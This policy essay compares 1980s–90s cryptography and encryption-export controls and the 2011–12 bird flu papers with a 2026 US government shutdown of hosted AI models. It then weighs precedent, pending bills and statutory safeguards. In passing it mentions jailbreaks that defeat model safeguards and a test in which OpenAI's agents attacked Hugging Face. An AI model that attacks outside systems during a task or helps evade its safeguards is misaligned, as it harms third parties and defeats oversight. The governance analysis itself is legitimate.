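Many university and corporate researchers took part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already routinely sending the NSA its cryptography papers. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, while Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, gives 35. Both say that the NSA raised concerns about two of them. By January 1988 the total had passed 500, and Landau knew of at least one researcher who had not published because of an NSA request.

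The agency stopped giving exact figures, but in 1989 it said it approved about 93 per cent of submissions (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). If that rate held for the first 500 papers, the agency had some objection to about 35 of them.

In 1984, Pierce called the scheme a failure, citing a book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The later submissions make that hard to accept. A 1994 report by the computing society ACM and the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found few requests for changes and no lasting chill on research. The two reports are not fully independent, because Landau co-wrote the first and the second cites it. It was also impossible to count the papers that researchers never wrote out of caution.

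The review's main weakness, that it could not legally stop someone from distributing a paper, became obvious in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose papers Hellman had presented in 1977, had written a paper at Xerox on fast, cheap encryption. Xerox officials said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, though the agency had no record of reviewing it. One of Merkle's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who broke no law when he sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Gilmore said he had heard that Xerox feared losing business with the agency, but Xerox denied this.

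Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review eventually "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had grown so rapidly. Corrigan-Gibbs says it lasted a decade, but the 1994 and 1996 reports describe it as still running, so it probably lost its importance well before it ended. An informal arrangement with the NSA worked for a few dozen academics who knew one another, but it suited companies with customers waiting to buy encryption much less well.

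### Export licences for encryption software

Most encryption products were on the US Munitions List in the early 1990s, so companies needed a State Department licence to export them. The department had a quicker procedure for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had published in 1977, used 56-bit keys, so it had 65,536 times as many possible keys as a 40-bit product.

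Foreign companies could build DES products from the published specification. By March 1994, an American trade association had found 152 such products, from countries including Israel, Russia and Switzerland, according to ACM. The American company Trusted Information Systems could not export the software that Britain's Ministry of Defence wanted, so its British subsidiary wrote and supplied a version using DES and another algorithm already available in Britain. Some of the work therefore went to British programmers.

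In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They closed it in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether putting such a program online was a crime.

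In December 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce still wrote stricter rules for encryption than for other software. It widened the definition of "export" to include posting a program online where foreigners could download it, and it withheld the usual exemption for publicly available software. Source code on a floppy disk needed a licence, but the same code printed on paper did not. In 1997 European volunteers used this exception to rebuild the encryption program PGP from scanned books of its source code.

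### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he needed one for the source code, for instructions in English and for an academic paper about the method. They dropped the demand for the paper in June 1995, after he sued. A district judge ruled for him in 1996 and again in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls.

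A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the second ruling by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that encryption source code is expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licence rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

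The majority held that judges could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). It did not hold that all software is speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for running computers.

This ruling did not become a lasting precedent. On 30 September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and a short order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the earlier opinion. Commerce changed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court returned the case to the district court without deciding it. A judge dismissed it in 2003.

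Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code online. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000) recounts that officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. The district court ruled against him because it thought source code was not expressive enough to be protected speech. The appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that national security can sometimes justify limits on such speech. It did not strike down the controls, and it told the district court to consider first whether Junger could still challenge the amended rules.

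Commerce had relaxed those rules in January 2000. Companies could now export most mass-market encryption, whatever the key length, after one technical review. People could post publicly available source code online without a review if they notified the government. Bernstein's victory in May 1999 may have hurried the change, which the White House announced that September. But software companies had been complaining about lost sales for years, and foreign products had already weakened the case for strict controls. Neither appeal produced a final judgment that the old controls were unconstitutional.

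### The bird flu papers

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which are a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Both teams wanted to publish, Fouchier's in *Science* and Kawaoka's in *Nature*. Supporters thought the work would help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, while critics feared that somebody would copy it or that a laboratory would have an accident.

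The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while the debate continued.

In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions of the two papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's main findings. The revisions had clarified the results, including how dangerous the virus was to the ferrets. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to share the withheld details only with the scientists and health agencies that needed them.

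The Dutch government had meanwhile turned to a different instrument, export controls. The American debate had taken it by surprise, and it saw an export licence as the only instrument available, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. On 7 March the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit, as CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). The requirement came from European controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, which exempt basic research and information already in the public domain.

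Fouchier at first refused to apply. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest and received the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that scientists did not need a licence to publish. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) quotes Fouchier as "stunned". In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, holding that the lower court should never have heard the case because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. He had published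 his paper under that licence, and the appeals ruling left undecided whether he had needed it.

### How frontier models differ

| Case | Who had the capability | Could officials withdraw access? | What they tried to control | How soon equivalents appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers, 1980s | A few dozen researchers at first | No, once a paper circulated | Text | Sometimes within about a year |
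| Encryption software, 1990s | Many companies, and anyone with a copy | No | Software, including readable source code | Already on sale abroad |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | At least two teams | No, once published | Text | Two teams succeeded at about the same time |
| Closed frontier models, 2026 | A few companies | Yes, within hours | A service | About four to seven months for hacking ability |
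| Open-weight models, 2026 | Anyone with a copy and enough computers | No | Downloadable weights | Copies spread at once |

Wallerstein thought cryptography suited voluntary review for reasons that rarely applied to other sciences. The field was tiny, with fewer than 100 papers published a year, the NSA understood cryptography because it used it, and few papers caused trouble. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Only a handful of companies build the leading closed models, and the NSA has relevant expertise, at least on hacking.

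But difficult cases are no longer rare. The NSA had concerns about two of the first few dozen cryptography papers, whereas every covered frontier model has by definition crossed a threshold of concern, and its successors will probably cross it too. Delay also does more harm. An academic could usually wait a few weeks for the NSA's comments, but a company may have spent a great deal of money on a model and have competitors about to release their own.

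Officials have much more power to withdraw access to a closed model than they had over a paper. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening. In January 1987, by contrast, the Patent Office, acting for the US Army, put a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that Adi Shamir and two other Israeli researchers had invented. Shamir was supposed to warn every American who had learned of the method that disclosing it could mean prison, but the researchers had already lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States the previous summer.

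A hosted service also makes selective access much easier. Officials could not find a workable way to give the bird flu details only to people who needed them, but Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved institutions. If a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, officials face the same problem they did with PGP.

The encryption rulings are only a partial guide to restrictions on a service. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code that other people could read, whereas Fable 5's customers never receive a copy of the model. The 1996 definition of "export" was broader than the ordinary one but still concerned software that a foreigner could download. The panel's criticism of open-ended official discretion applies more easily to Lutnick's letter, although the panel's opinion no longer has legal force.

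The old controls still had some use even though equivalents existed. Defenders of the encryption rules told ACM's panel that foreign intelligence targets would rather buy a finished product from a trusted company than download a program from the internet. American companies dominated that market. Inman also found that foreigners adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared. This is a fair argument for controls that look easy to evade, but it is weaker for AI. Two people need compatible software to exchange encrypted messages, whereas an attacker can switch to another model without anyone else's agreement.

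The encryption controls also harmed defenders, a problem Inman came to take more seriously. Decades later, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design as an example of the harm that weak security outside government can do.

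## What precedent the actions of 2026 set

The encryption disputes of the 1990s ended without a final judgment on the old controls, and so far the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has also ended without one. Lutnick's letter may still make it easier for a later administration to restrict a model. Judges will give the letter little weight until a court has approved something similar, but agencies and presidents can copy it without waiting for a court's approval.

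### What binds a court

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter set no judicial precedent, because he lifted the controls before any judge ruled on the power he claimed. If BIS sends another developer a similar letter in 2028, government lawyers can cite the first one, but the judge will still have to decide whether answering a prompt is an export.

The year's most important judicial precedent is the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" in the Pentagon case. Because challenges under the statute in that case go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the reading applies to every developer unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally withdraw the panel's judgment, as the Ninth Circuit did with Bernstein's victory in 1999. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic in California binds the parties but not other judges.

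### How practice becomes evidence of power

A president can sometimes strengthen a legal claim to a power without winning a case. In the steel seizure case, Justice Felix Frankfurter voted against Truman but wrote in a separate opinion that judges could learn what executive power includes from "a systematic, unbroken, executive practice, long pursued to the knowledge of the Congress". He found only three comparable seizures, all from the second half of 1941, and thought they were too few to establish such a practice.

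The Supreme Court used this reasoning to uphold a president's order in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Iran, the United States had agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in U.S. courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Ronald Reagan then suspended the lawsuits by executive order. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, had filed one of them, claiming that Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant.

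The Court found no statute that authorised Reagan to suspend the claims, but it upheld his order. Presidents had been settling such claims since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had passed laws to help carry out the settlements. Congress had also held hearings on the Iran agreement but passed no law or resolution against it, and the Court counted this in Reagan's favour. Critical hearings on AI in 2027 might therefore do little to stop a similar argument. A House resolution against shutting down models by letter would be clearer evidence of disagreement, and it would not need Trump's signature.

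The practice of restricting AI models is still far too short to support such a claim. It consists of one letter that was in effect for 18 days and a series of requests. Congress has not been silent either. Four members questioned Lutnick within a week, and the House had already voted in January to give BIS the power over remote access that he later claimed. Keeping the testing framework secret also weakens any later argument from practice, because Congress can hardly accept a framework it has not seen.

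Suppose, though, that BIS sends five more letters over the next eight years, developers obey each one, and Congress keeps funding the officials who write them. A government lawyer in 2034 could tell a judge that Congress knew about the practice and paid for it. That argument might help the government defend its reading of an unclear word in ECRA. It would give weaker support to a claim of constitutional power, because the Court said in *Dames & Moore* that past practice does not create power by itself.

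### What stays behind in the agencies

Biden's main AI order is no longer in force, but the testing agreements his officials signed with Anthropic and OpenAI remain. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes CAISI as created under Biden and strengthened under Trump. "Strengthened" is generous, given that Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls the centre underfunded and notes that it has no confirmed director. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects Congress to ask how changes in staff and leadership have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

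Executive Order 14409 could have similar lasting effects even if a later president revoked it. The NSA would still have its classified benchmark, earlier results to compare with new models, and analysts who know how to run the tests. Anthropic's engineers would still know whom to call. Some of this would soon become less useful, because a hacking test that is difficult in 2026 may be too easy a year later, and someone would have to fund a harder one.

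A developer that has scheduled a month of government access before one launch will probably do the same for the next, whether or not the order and the benchmark are still in use. De Mooy (2026) warns in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a process built on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". She accepts that officials should review models with advanced hacking abilities before release, but objects to a review without published thresholds, deadlines or results.

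Four days before the letter to Anthropic, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Ordinary rulemaking would have been slower, but the resulting rule would have been harder to discard. BIS, for example, took 18 months to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would not enforce it.

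### What a successor could revoke or widen

A successor could end the testing scheme with a one-sentence order, and could expand it almost as easily. The NSA director could lower the secret threshold, and a new order could add biological weapons to the test. BIS could also send Lutnick's letter to OpenAI or Google, changing little more than the names. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that the administration still has all the AI instruments it had before the November elections, including the June order.

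The first use of an unusual power is often the hardest to defend politically. Trump used this one despite promising less regulation, so a Democratic president who shut down a model could cite his example to Republican critics. The R Street Institute expects a later administration to use export controls the same way against any company that has become inconvenient.

Democrats in Congress have already adopted the informal method. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democratic leaders of House committees have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, though no federal statute requires the companies to do so.

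### Rozenshtein's call for standards

Rozenshtein thinks the letter had a plausible basis in export law but contained no standards. He wants Congress to decide whether frontier models should need licences and, if so, to write "meaningful standards and a defined process". Congress is the right body to ask because a judge could strike down a bad letter but not design a licensing system, and an agency could later abandon any system it designed.

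Besides setting standards, Congress would have to state that the new procedure was the only way to restrict access to a hosted model. Otherwise, a commerce secretary who could not meet the new standard might send another is-informed letter under ECRA. If Congress did so, a president who ignored the procedure would be defying Congress, which even Justice Clark's reasoning in the steel seizure case would not allow.

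### Amodei's power to block a model

On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testing had found to pose unacceptable risks. He compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The power would cover only hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make these dangers worse. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

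Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan alongside the essay. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In extreme cases, an agency could restrict a model already in use. As a safeguard, the agency might have to ask a court to impose the restriction, or be allowed to act only on a listed violation rather than its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

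Under the strictest version of that plan, officials could not have shut down Fable 5 on 12 June. They could have acted only if a report or evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if Anthropic or an independent evaluator had found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amazon's report met neither condition. On the public evidence, that would have been the right result, but the same rule would have stopped officials from shutting down a model whose safeguards really had collapsed. Anthropic's plan also includes a better option for emergencies, a provisional order that lapses unless a court upholds it within a set period. Congress would have to let officials issue one on any credible evidence, including a competitor's report.

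Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance. The proposed thresholds spare small companies, but a growing competitor would face new costs just as it became a threat to Anthropic. This is a reason to examine the thresholds closely, but not a reason to oppose court review or equal treatment, which would protect that competitor too.

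### OpenAI's compulsory test

OpenAI proposed a different arrangement on 3 June in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

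In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the plan, Khan (2026) argues that a test nobody can fail does not really hold any model back. She thinks publicity and later liability may be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She also objects that the deadline would let models through just when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a short extension instead. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could perhaps do the assessments itself without building up a new industry of private assessors.

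OpenAI's plan would have created a public record of Fable 5's safeguards before anyone complained about them. Officials who wanted to withdraw the model after Amazon's report would still have needed another power, quite possibly export controls. In September, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and for shared rules on when AI development should slow or stop, which suggests it had come to see a need for firmer limits.

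### R Street's objection to export controls

The R Street Institute opposes using export controls on AI models at all, arguing that such controls work only where inspectors can track something physical. It describes the Fable order as the compulsory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier, with even less process than his voluntary scheme.

R Street is right that sorting customers by nationality is difficult, but it goes too far in claiming that a hosted model has no chokepoint. Anthropic's shutdown of both models showed that the provider's servers are a very effective one. The objection is therefore a reason not to use nationality to decide who may send a prompt, but it does not rule out every control on software. A government that rejected the June method would still need another way to deal with a dangerous model.

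### Speed and secrecy

In the *Federalist* essays of 1788, Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for executive discretion, that one person in charge can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group. Those qualities would help against a dangerous model, because an attacker with a working jailbreak may need only hours, while Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act.

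Advance notice could make the danger worse. If officials announced on Monday that they would shut off access to a model on Friday because its safeguards had failed, attackers would have four days to exploit it. Publishing an explanation might also reveal the jailbreak to more people or expose an intelligence source. A threshold that Congress writes into law may be out of date before the first case arises.

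These are good reasons to let officials act first, but they do not justify leaving a company without an explanation or review for weeks. Congress has provided for both fast action and prompt review in aviation, the field Amodei uses as his model. In an emergency, the FAA can suspend an airline's certificate immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. Under that timetable, Anthropic could have had a first ruling by 19 June, eleven days before Lutnick lifted the controls.

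The government could also publish the abilities that make a model subject to review while keeping the test questions secret. De Mooy points out that it published the key lengths at which encryption controls applied but kept its own assessment methods classified.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would create new powers over models or add to existing ones. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

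| Proposal | Main sponsors | Power over models | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development, release or internal use that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | In a House committee; Trahan was rewriting it without Obernolte's agreement |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers would have to be able to shut their systems down; the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in the House; Lieu planned to keep pushing it |
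| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |
| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (Democrat) | The National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing models | Part of a policy framework from July |

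The FRONTIER Act comes closest to replacing the June letter. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. The act covers internal use, so the secretary could have acted on a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the public evidence about Fable 5 would probably not have met the act's standard of imminent catastrophe.

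*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. Trahan's rewrite makes that timetable doubtful. Her version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse if it does not pass by early January.

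Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and far more Republican votes in both chambers to override a veto. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* reports that in March the White House asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The FRONTIER Act might avoid that objection by putting its new official inside the Commerce Department.

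Congress can also attach conditions to funding. A spending bill could bar the Commerce Department from restricting a model without a written finding, and Trump could reject that condition only by vetoing the whole bill.

The annual defence bill may also affect the legal argument. Some lawmakers want it to ban Chinese companies from using the most advanced American chips remotely. If Congress passed that ban without covering models, a developer could argue that legislators know how to regulate remote access when they want to.

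### What a statute would have to settle

| Issue | The letter of 12 June | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models | A public list of dangerous abilities and the level of harm that justifies an order |
| Evidence | No detailed explanation | A written finding, with any secret parts available to judges and congressional committees |
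| Notice | Effective immediately | Several days, except in an emergency |
| Time limit | Until BIS changed or withdrew it | Thirty days, renewable only on new evidence |
| Appeal | No ordinary court review | A first decision within about a week |
| Rivals | Applied to one company | The same test for models of similar ability |

Several of these rules come from the Atlantic Council, which also wants the executive branch to send its written finding to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The finding would matter more than the 30-day limit. Lutnick's controls lasted only 18 days, so the limit would not have shortened them, but he would have had to explain what Fable 5 could do that other models could not.

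The Atlantic Council demands too much evidence when it asks for proof of "broad, ongoing harm". Officials would have to wait for an attack before they could act. A better standard would be credible evidence that serious harm is likely to occur before a normal hearing could take place.

The Atlantic Council would have CAISI judge the danger and let BIS act only on CAISI's written finding. This would separate the technical question from the decision to punish a company, but it could make developers more guarded with CAISI's testers. The Council therefore recommends a threshold for review that does not depend on what companies volunteer. That would help with routine testing, but officials would still rely on tips about new jailbreaks, and Congress might have to protect companies that report them in good faith.

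An appeal matters even if a model's weights turn out not to be speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is uncertain whether weights are speech. A prompt decision and access to a judge would also help a company shut down by mistake.

Equal treatment is difficult in an emergency because officials cannot test every competing model before they act, but they could test them soon afterwards. Within a few days of Amazon's report, CAISI could have tried the same technique on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. The administration would then have had to restrict those models too or explain why it had singled out Fable 5.
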